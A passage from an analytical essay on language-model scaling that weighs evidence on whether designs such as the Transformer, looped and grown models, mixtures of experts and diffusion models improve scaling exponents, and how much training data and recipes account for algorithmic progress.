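Some designs could in theory have a better scaling exponent, and several experiments seem to have found such designs. If those results hold up, premise 1 is true only near the scales tested so far. The reported effect varies widely, from one case where the multiplier more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute to others where it rises by about a tenth.

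### The LSTM and the Transformer

The largest effect is the Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on web text and fitted a power law to the lowest loss each reached at each compute budget, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times the Transformer's compute to reduce it to 2.5. The fitted curves give a compute ratio of about 77 at the budgets of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

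The exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Their ratio is 1.39, so the Transformer's multiplier grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of 2.4 each time its compute rises tenfold.

These numbers come from tiny models. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million, and both read texts of only 128 tokens. The largest runs took 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. The LSTM's fitted curve reaches a loss of 2.5 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, so even the 29× figure seems to need some extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues use a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs for 2023 and growth of 4.1× a year, which implies about 3 × 10^18 for 2017. The 77× figure therefore extends the curves to 15 to 30 times the compute of the largest runs.

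Translation results from 2017 suggest that this estimate of the Transformer's advantage is roughly right. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used them to put the advantage at 20× to 50×. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs to train and did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10^19. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 and roughly matched a system that took 1.2 × 10^21. But that last system was an ensemble of convolutional networks, so the comparison isn't with an LSTM, and the use of several models inflates the ratio.

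### Why newer recurrent models keep up

These results need not contradict the xLSTM experiments, in which a recurrent model outperformed the Transformer at every budget tested. The old and new recurrent designs have little in common beyond a fixed-size memory.

Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM at every size, while their Transformers grew from 2 layers to 16 as they got wider. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse at every size and had a lower exponent. Widening the single-layer LSTM mostly enlarged a less useful part of the network, the part that converts tokens to numbers and back. In the largest LSTM, that part has 19 million parameters and the recurrent layer has about 1.2 million. In the largest Transformer, more than half of the parameters are in the layers between the two conversions. A single-layer LSTM would have most of its parameters in the recurrent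 layer only at widths above about 6,300, and the widest in the experiment was 384, so the measured slope may not hold for much larger LSTMs.

Newer recurrent models keep most of the Transformer's structure and replace only the attention layers. They stack many layers, each adding a correction to a running result, and normalize the numbers between layers to keep them in a useful range. Training them in parallel on long texts can also correct mistakes that depend on words far back, whereas the LSTM's training program traced errors back over only 32 tokens. The newer models also have much larger memories, with a single recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid carrying about 550,000 numbers from one token to the next, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the widest LSTM.

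The experiment can't show which of these ingredients matters most, because the LSTM lacked all of them. Liu and Gore's theory suggests that depth matters most, because a model that stays at one layer as it grows can't reduce the part of the loss caused by limited depth.

### Growing a model during training

Chen and colleagues looked for a better exponent in changes to the Transformer itself. They divide its layers into an opening part, a core and a closing part, and then make three changes:

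- **A boundary operator.** In a standard Transformer the running result grows from layer to layer, so later layers change it by a smaller and smaller fraction. The operator replaces the running result h with Norm(h) + αe, where Norm scales h back to a standard size, e is the output of the opening part, and α is a number that sets how much of e to add. It acts before each pass through the core and before the closing part, so that later layers can have their full effect.
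- **Looping.** The model runs the core more than once with the same parameters.
- **Growth.** Training starts with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through. The extra passes can reuse the existing parameters, or the training program can copy the trained core layers and then train the copies separately.

At one of the smaller sizes, for example, the grown model runs 11 layers for each token at first and 17 after the switch, so early training needs less compute per token. The best time to switch was between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training.

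Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately and trained it at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The table gives compute multipliers over a standard Transformer. (The 10^18 figure for growth by looping is a calculation from two of their published ratios.)

| Design | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | Rise per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers, no other change | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0% |
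| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Growth by looping, with boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.36 | 10% |
| Growth by copying layers, with boundary operator | 1.30 | 1.55 | 9% |

To test the last design at a larger scale, they trained a version with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget in their fit for that dataset. Its loss was 0.03 lower than the fit predicted. The fitted curves give the design a multiplier of 1.8 at this budget and 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, a rise of about 11% per tenfold increase in compute.

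That run is good evidence about the grown model, but the multiplier also depends on the standard Transformer's curve, which the run doesn't test. If a standard Transformer also did better than its fitted curve at 10^21 FLOPs, the true multiplier would be lower than 1.8.

Another reason for caution about the projection to 10^25 FLOPs is that it assumes developers will keep adding layers as budgets grow. Chen and colleagues think the advantage grows because larger models have more layers, and a standard Transformer wastes a growing share of them. They measured how many layers it takes before a model's provisional prediction gets close to its final one. At 10^20 FLOPs, it took 20 layers in a deep standard Transformer, 24 in a model of the same depth with the boundary operator, and 36 in the grown model. When they made models wider without making them deeper, the boundary operator's multiplier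 stopped rising.

Growth is also more a training method than an architecture. Only the boundary operator is purely an architectural change, and its multiplier rises by just 6% with each tenfold increase in compute.

### The comparison with GPT-3

Chen and colleagues also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about one-twentieth of the compute. Their model scored 0.387 on CORE, an average over 22 benchmark tasks, using 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, while the GPT-3 model scored 0.385 using 2.31 × 10^22.

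Most of this gap comes from improvements since GPT-3's release in 2020, such as newer components, a better optimizer and text filtered for educational value. A standard Transformer trained in 2026 would benefit from them too. Chen and colleagues also fitted CORE scores for standard Transformers, which need 2.5 to 3.5 times the compute of the grown design to match the various GPT-3 models. Dividing 19 by these numbers gives the standard Transformer's own compute advantage over GPT-3, a factor of 5 to 8. The GPT-3 score is itself an estimate from a different evaluation, and Chen and colleagues describe the 20× as indicative only.

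### Looping at matched compute

Other teams have found that looping makes a model worse. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token. Some had 20 different layers. Others had fewer and ran the middle ones two, four or eight times. They fitted the formula

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B/D^β

where N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec the number in the loop, and r the number of passes. If φ were 1, looping a block r times would be as good as having r different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra passes would achieve nothing. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore worth about 1.9 different blocks, but need the compute of four.

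The disadvantage didn't shrink with scale. With four passes, the looped models trailed by 0.05 to 0.08 in loss across the main experiment, and by 0.061 in a test with about 20 times that experiment's largest budget. Since loss falls more slowly as budgets grow, a constant gap in loss means a growing gap in compute. By a rough calculation from the fit for standard Transformers, a gap of 0.06 is equivalent to a 1.8-fold difference in compute at 2 × 10^19 FLOPs and a 2.4-fold difference at 4 × 10^20.

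This conflicts less with Chen and colleagues than it seems to, because they also found that sharing parameters between passes wastes compute, by 6% to 16% at every scale they tested. Their gains came from the boundary operator and from growth, neither of which Schwethelm and colleagues used in the same form. Better connections between passes helped in both studies. When Schwethelm and colleagues passed several running results between loops in parallel, φ rose to 0.65.

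*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026), a study of a more stable kind of looped model, held the number of parameters fixed while increasing the compute budget. For a model with 140 million parameters, the best average number of passes rose from 2 at 10^18 FLOPs to 10 at 6.4 × 10^19, and the looped models had lower loss than the same model without looping. But at the larger budget, a model of that size without looping trains on over 500 tokens per parameter, so anyone free to choose the size would use a bigger model. The result matters for phones and other devices with little memory, but it can't show that looping improves the compute-optimal exponent.

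The same problem affects *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different kind of recurrence. Its model feeds the final internal result for each token into the processing of the next one. It also uses a "thought token", an extra step between words in which it runs the same layers again before predicting. With equal training compute, this model trailed a standard Transformer with twice as many layers by 0.014 bits per byte at the smallest compute budget and by 0.001 at the largest. A recurrent model with twice the layers and no thought tokens went from 0.011 behind the Transformer to 0.005 ahead.

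The growing advantage that Huang and colleagues report may not reflect a better scaling exponent. They kept each model's size fixed as compute rose eightfold, so the standard Transformer ended up with 160 tokens per parameter and had little left to gain from more text. They fitted no scaling law and don't claim a general trend. Within their recurrent design, real extra layers beat thought tokens by a margin that grew from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte as the training data increased.

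*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, gives the best evidence for looping. All its models are mixtures of experts, and the looped ones run the middle half of their layers twice. The looped models are also narrower and have more experts, so that compute per token, total parameters and memory for keys and values stay within about 4% of the ordinary model's. A dense model (one that runs all its parameters on every token) can't be adjusted this way, which may be why looping failed for Schwethelm and colleagues.

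The looped models had lower loss than the ordinary models at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. They saved 7% to 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 15% to 18% at 10^21, which corresponds to multipliers of about 1.1 and 1.2. The fitted compute exponent was 0.250 for the looped models and 0.237 for the ordinary ones. The multiplier rose about 9% to 10% per tenfold increase in compute, close to what Chen and colleagues found with different data and a different way of adding depth.

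### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts are the most important case in practice, because many leading models already use them. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group to measure their compute multiplier over dense models. It grew with compute, and also with sparsity, meaning that a smaller share of the experts runs on each token. Their formula is

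multiplier = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C + g)

where Â is the share of experts that run plus about 0.016, and g depends on the size of each expert. If 3.1% of the experts run, Â is 0.047. Taking the logarithm to base 10, which roughly reproduces their published prediction, a tenfold increase in compute changes the multiplier by a factor of 0.047^(−0.0761) ≈ 1.26. If 10% of the experts run, the factor is 1.18.

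The sparser design has a predicted multiplier of over 7 at 10^22 FLOPs. The formula implies a multiplier of about 2.8 at 10^18 FLOPs and 14 at 10^25. It is based on runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the figures for 10^22 and 10^25 are extrapolations.

They tested the prediction with a model that runs 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it reached a slightly lower loss than a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, and it used about a seventh of the compute. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a later model family from the same developers, also gives a compute multiplier of over 7 for a similar design. These tests support the size of the multiplier at one scale, but they are weaker evidence that it grows with compute. The evidence for growth still depends on the smaller runs.

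Tian and colleagues found a growing multiplier, and one simplification in their analysis probably led them to underestimate its growth. They fitted total loss as a plain power law of compute, with no irreducible term. Total loss flattens as a model approaches the irreducible loss, and the better design gets there sooner, so this method should make that design's curve look too shallow.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as constant, assuming a compute multiplier of 2 at every scale based on earlier literature. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyzes theoretically when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents. Sanderson and colleagues expect the largest gains in very large models. They cite a 7× training speedup for an early mixture of experts and a later model that matched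 a dense one with 40% of the compute, a multiplier of 2.5. These estimates vary partly because the designs differ in sparsity, but a constant factor of 2 still looks too low for current models, given Ant Group's direct test.

All of these figures count FLOPs, and the multiplier for mixtures of experts is probably lower in chip time or money. The test model stores almost three times as many parameters as the dense model it was compared with, and a large mixture of experts has to send tokens between chips that hold different experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) criticizes existing scaling laws for mixtures of experts because they ignore how efficiently real hardware runs each design.

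### Telling a changed exponent from a changed coefficient

The simplest test is to plot the compute multiplier against compute and see whether the multiplier keeps rising. Within the tested range, researchers can find it by interpolating between measured losses, as Chen and colleagues did, without guessing the irreducible loss.

The effect is small, which makes it hard to detect. Suppose the multiplier rises by 11% per tenfold increase in compute, and we measure it at two budgets with a standard error of 10% each time. The standard error of the change is then √2 × 10%, or about 14%. For the rise to be twice that error, the two budgets must differ by a factor of about 500. If each measurement had a standard error of 5%, a factor of 23 would be enough. If reducible loss falls with compute as C^(−1/6), an error of just 1.6% in reducible loss produces a 10% error in the multiplier.

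More runs reduce random error, but they don't help if one design's settings get worse with scale. When Chen and colleagues gave the boundary-operator model the standard Transformer's settings, its loss at one small size rose by only 0.0078, but its advantage in scaling exponent disappeared. Conversely, bad settings for the larger standard Transformers can make a rival design appear to have an advantage that it lacks.

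Extrapolation also depends on the irreducible loss. In *SMELT*, the looped design has the better exponent, but its fitted irreducible loss is 0.005 higher. If both fitted values were exact, its advantage would grow for a while, then shrink and finally reverse. The researchers attribute the 0.005 to noise, which is reasonable, but the same noise could also have affected the exponent. Their projected saving at 10^22 FLOPs is about 20% for the two sparser settings, with 95% intervals from zero to about 50%.

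The most convincing check is to train both designs well beyond the range of the fit. Few studies have done so:

| Comparison | Budgets in the fit (FLOPs) | Change in multiplier per tenfold compute | Runs beyond that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM | Up to about 2 × 10^17 | 2.4× | None |
| Mixture of experts over dense model | 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 | 1.26× | Both designs, one run each |
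| Growth by copying layers over standard Transformer | 10^18 to 10^20 | 1.09× | Grown model only |
| *SMELT* over ordinary mixture of experts | 10^19 to 2 × 10^21 | 1.09× to 1.10× | None |
| Dense model with four passes over standard Transformer | 5 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 | Falls | Both designs, one run each |

Even a real change in the exponent may have little effect. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer without four improvements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern Transformer, and they treat the two as nearly identical. But that difference implies a multiplier that rises by about 11% per tenfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues project the same rate for model growth and describe it as a better exponent. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 1.7, compared with more than 80 at the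 rate fitted for the Transformer over the LSTM.

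## How much the training data decides

Matched comparisons keep the training data fixed and change the design. To find out whether data matters more than design, we also need experiments that do the reverse. These are harder to score, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

### From loss on one text to loss on another

A loss-to-loss curve avoids this problem. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training and measure each one's loss on two different texts. They plot one loss against the other, which gives a curve that the model moves down as it trains. If a new design or dataset produces a different curve, that change has altered what the model has learned by the time it reaches a given loss.

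Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, drew such curves from more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama (a Transformer) and Mamba on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu, which contains educational web pages, C4, which contains general web text, and a version of The Pile, a mixture that includes code and scientific papers. They also varied the tokenizer, model size, context length and optimizer settings, and they added models that other developers had published. The curves fit the formula

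L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are a model's losses on the two texts, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses it could reach on them given its training data, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the dataset moved the curve a lot, while replacing Llama with Mamba hardly moved it. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. Test loss here is the loss on the correct answer to a benchmark question.

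| Training data | Model | Loss on unseen text from the same dataset | Average loss on five tests | Loss on MMLU | Average on the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 4.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 4.49 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.74 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 4.68 |
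| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 4.65 |

Switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers the average test loss by 0.7 to 0.9, while switching architecture changes it by at most 0.16. But most of the data effect comes from the exam questions in MMLU, for which educational web pages are very good training data. On the other four tests, Mamba's lead over Llama on FineWeb-Edu (0.17) is about as large as Llama's gain from the switch from C4 (0.16). So data matters more than architecture here, but partly because some datasets resemble the test.

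This is good evidence for premise 2, the claim that loss largely determines capability, as long as the two models trained on the same data. It provides little evidence about recall from long texts, because the models trained on at most about 3,000 tokens at a time.

The curves show how loss on one text relates to loss on another, but not how much compute an architecture needs to reach a given loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues make this distinction and conclude that developers can choose whichever architecture trains most efficiently, without worrying that it will do worse on tests.

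### What better data is worth

Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens from one of three web datasets. *Physics of Language Models* reports their average scores on ten benchmarks as 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 for DCLM and 60.1 for Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC. That 7-point spread is larger than the gain on the same benchmarks from Canon layers, the paper's proposed architectural change, which lets neighboring tokens exchange information more directly.

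Part of Nemotron-CC's advantage probably comes from text that a language model has rewritten. In earlier experiments from the same series, a model often couldn't answer questions about a fact that its training text repeated 100 times in the same words, but it could when the text stated the fact in several different ways.

Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. They added controlled amounts of noise to training text to lower its quality, and found that cleaner text lets a smaller model reach the same loss. However, random noise only crudely approximates the difference between a good web page and a bad one.

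These results raise the possibility that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some estimates subtract the effect of compute and count all the remaining improvement as algorithmic, including the effect of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that better data may explain most of that remainder.

People who argue that training data matters more than architecture often compare Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The two have nearly the same architecture, but Qwen3 is far better at math, code and exam questions. Alibaba trained it on large amounts of text aimed at such tasks, much of it written by other models, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 may still know more about material that common benchmarks don't cover, such as old forum posts.

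The example is suggestive, but Qwen3 also trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with about 2 trillion for Llama 2. For models of equal size, that is 18 times as much compute, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to data quality.

Another objection is that good synthetic data is itself the product of algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games it played against itself, and most people would call that an algorithmic advance. Similarly, a collection of math problems with checkable answers became much more valuable once reinforcement learning on language models worked. I think these advances do count as algorithmic, but they don't help the case for architecture, because developers can rewrite web pages or generate math problems without changing the network's layout.

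### Old and new recipes crossed with old and new data

We could measure how much the model recipe and the data each contribute by training old and new recipes on both old and new datasets, with equal compute. Patel and Han ran this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to) to UltraFineWeb (filtered with a trained classifier). They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, then calculated how much less compute the newer versions needed to match the older ones.

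| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | About 15 |

The table gives compute multipliers over the 2019 combination. Better data was worth 12×, and better recipes were worth 3.7×. (The figure of 15 is a calculation from their joint gain of 1.57× a year.)

Patel and Han describe the recipe and data gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But independent gains would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44×, and the measured joint gain is only about 15×. With the 2025 data already in use, the 2025 recipe added a gain of only about 15/12 ≈ 1.25×. The shortfall may be partly a measurement problem, since very small models score close to guessing, where improvements hardly show.

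The experiment probably underestimates the effect of design. GPT-2 and OLMo 2 are both Transformers that run all their parameters on every token, so the 3.7× leaves out the earlier switch from LSTMs and the later one to mixtures of experts. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design made large training runs possible by preventing crashes and unstable updates. A run of 10^19 FLOPs doesn't need those improvements. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text.

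The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because training on ordinary English prose helps more on these tests and The Pile contains a lot of code, patents and legal opinions. The 3.7× figure includes the effect of better optimizers and learning-rate schedules, so architecture alone accounts for less. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, which could increase the contribution of data.

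This supports the view that architecture contributed little to recent progress at small scale. But a forecaster who had projected only the number of available tokens would have missed the 12-fold gain, which came from researchers finding better ways to collect and filter text. Data quality depends on research, as architecture does, and is about as hard to project.

### When fresh text runs short

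Most of the newer datasets in that experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, so filtering can't keep producing gains forever. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3% while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. If that continues, developers will have to make many passes, called epochs, through the same text.

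After enough epochs, a model begins to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter Transformer on 75 million tokens. Its loss on unseen text was lowest after 16 epochs and then rose.

The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β also becomes inaccurate when models overfit. In the formula, having less data adds the same amount to the loss of a small model and a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens for many epochs and found that the penalty for having less data grew with model size. Large models have more parameters to memorize with. A design that makes better use of a small number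 of parameters might therefore do well on repeated text, even if it does badly on fresh text.

Looping, which reuses layers and is somewhat less compute-efficient on fresh text, is such a design. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested it on repeated text as well, training models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters for ten epochs on 100 million tokens. The best number of passes through the looped layers rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. The best model without looping needed 7.5 × 10^18 FLOPs to reach a loss of 3.40, 2.2 times as much compute as a looped model.

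They think overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not how many layers it runs. Two results support this. Larger models needed stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by shrinking all parameters slightly at each update, but models with more loops did not. The benefit also disappeared when each pass had its own parameters. The comparison isn't perfect, because every model trained for ten epochs and the best number varies with model size. Still, the ranking of two designs reversed when fresh text ran out, so we can't use a matched comparison on fresh text to determine which design is best on repeated text.

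### Diffusion models and next-token models

Diffusion language models learn to restore a random share of tokens hidden by the training program, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. The network is usually still a Transformer, so the main change is to the training task, not the architecture.

Because the gaps change every time, each epoch gives the model new problems to solve. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 epochs. They fitted a formula, first proposed by Muennighoff and colleagues, for how much fresh text would be as useful as U tokens repeated for E epochs:

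D′ = U × [1 + R(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))]

A larger R means that repeated text keeps its value for longer. They found an R of about 31 for next-token models and 494 for diffusion models, which gives these values:

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh text, next-token model | Equivalent fresh text, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 × U | 4.0 × U |
| 20 | 15 × U | 20 × U |
| 100 | 31 × U | 91 × U |

Trained on 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, and the best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar result for models with a billion parameters and estimates a more than threefold gain in data efficiency.

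But the advantage takes a lot of compute. On fresh text, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that diffusion overtakes next-token prediction at a compute budget proportional to U^2.17, where U is the number of unique training tokens. For 100 million tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs. That is about 16,000 times the compute that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would use for one pass over the same text.

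For 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives a threshold of about 3 × 10^30 FLOPs, which is 300,000 times the compute of a 10^25 FLOP training run. That extrapolates far beyond the data, and the true threshold may be lower. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, diffusion did better on benchmarks with 500 million unique tokens and at most 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, about a third of the compute the formula predicts. But even a threshold 1,000 times lower would require more compute than is feasible for now.

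Later experiments suggest that the next-token models in these comparisons were also badly tuned. Both kinds of model had used a weight decay of 0.1, which is standard for a single epoch but too weak for many. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

| Weight decay | Loss of next-token model | Loss of diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
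| Much stronger | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay helped both models and removed diffusion's lead. (The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the remaining gap of 0.06 doesn't show that diffusion is worse.)

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, using models with 600 million parameters trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. A plain next-token model averaged 46.8 on six benchmarks, and a diffusion model scored 48.1. A next-token model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, averaged 51.3.

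Hiding tokens seems to help a little on top of these methods. When Xu and colleagues added it to well-tuned next-token training, the gain was the same as from having 1.3 times as much unique text. Next-token models can therefore use the helpful part of diffusion without changing their architecture.

### Replacing data with compute

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They used the same kind of Transformer throughout and changed only the training recipe:

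| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned size and number of epochs | 3.75 | 1 |
| Weight decay up to about 30 times stronger | 3.43 | 2.3 |
| Many separately trained models, with their predictions combined | 3.17 | 5.2 |

The data multiplier is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. The last two rows are extrapolated to infinitely large models, and the last row is also extrapolated to infinitely many of them. The best result without such extrapolation came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and had a multiplier of 3.75.

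Combining models, called ensembling, helps because each one learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. A single model can keep most of the benefit, so a company may not have to run every model for every user. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, the small model kept 83% of the improvement.

They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Loss fell with data at nearly the same rate under all three recipes, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, so the multipliers should stay roughly constant as datasets grow. This resembles the conventional wisdom about architectures, that a better method changes the coefficient but not the exponent. However, the fits use only four dataset sizes, all thousands of times smaller than those of leading models.

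Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain. An ensemble with 18 billion total parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion. Training the ensemble for even one epoch takes about 10^19 FLOPs, while training a single model on a billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio takes about 3 × 10^17. Using a tenth of the data therefore takes at least 30 times the compute.

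Training method clearly matters more when data is scarce, since researchers have found five- to tenfold gains in data efficiency within a couple of years. Architecture may also matter somewhat more, given the result for looping, but most of the gains came from weight decay, ensembling and changes to the training task, all with ordinary Transformers. None of these experiments compared recurrent models with Transformers on repeated text, so we don't know whether the two would still perform almost equally well in that setting.

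### What human learners show

Children learn their first language from far fewer words than any leading model trains on. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition built around this fact. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits training data to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes such amounts as realistic for a developing child, whereas current language models train on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many.

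The BabyLM rules allow up to ten epochs and don't limit FLOPs, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), so entrants can use more compute to make up for limited data. Here too, the winners have mostly changed the training task. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that GPT-BERT, which combines predicting the next token with predicting hidden ones, won both tracks in 2024. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track also learned by predicting hidden tokens, and adjusted which tokens to hide as it trained.

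Humans learn language from about 100 million words, so not every learning system needs as much data as current models do. This counts against premise 3, that the designs tried so far are a fair sample of those that could exist. If a method with even a hundredth of the human advantage exists, it would cut the data needed by a factor of 100.

It's much less clear that the advantage comes from architecture. Children also see, touch and move things, ask questions, and get answers from people who know what confuses them. Evolution shaped their brains before any of this learning began. A word count leaves all of this out. The comparison is also unfair because a language model uses part of its training text to learn facts about medicine, law and thousands of other subjects that no child knows.

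O'Neill, replying to Patel, accepts that the gap in data efficiency is about a million-fold but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". It seems reasonable to compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together, since a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. On that view, what matters is how quickly a finished model learns something new, and we can't infer that from the size of its pretraining dataset.

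A method that matched human data efficiency could still need as much training compute as current models, or more. A child's brain is active for years while it takes in those 100 million words, so it may do a great deal of computation for each one. Such a method would remove the shortage of text from a forecast, but not the compute requirement.

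## How much past progress came from better design

The oldest recipe Patel and Han tested dates from 2019, after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM. Studies that go back further try to measure software progress. This is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data.

Researchers estimate the contribution of better design in two ways. They fit a trend to results from past models, or they remove improvements from a modern model one at a time (ablation) and measure how much more compute it needs without each one. For roughly the decade up to 2023, the trend implies that software made training about 22,000 times as efficient, while ablations on small models account for a factor of less than 10.

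### Fitting a trend to past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that better software works like extra parameters and extra data. In year Y, a model with N parameters and D tokens performs as if it had

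N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) parameters and D × e^(b(Y − Y0)) tokens

where Y0 is a reference year and a and b are fitted rates of progress. Because compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate a + b, and it halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the figure of 22,000×. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so even on this estimate compute contributed more than software. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× between models in their data.

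The separate estimate for the Transformer's contribution is 7.2× (with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×). That is about a fifth of the 22,000× total on a log scale (ln 7.2/ln 22,000 ≈ 0.2), which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. But this estimate assumes that the Transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every budget.

The data can't show whether that assumption is right. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula with exponents that change over time, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose. Newer models also tended to use more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of a later date from the effect of more compute. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better data.

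### A bias from how developers choose their budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies' choices of dataset size can also bias these estimates. Suppose a company with better algorithms than its rivals can beat them with less data, and saves money by training on less. The record will then contain models that did surprisingly well with small datasets, so the fit will underestimate the value of data and credit too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

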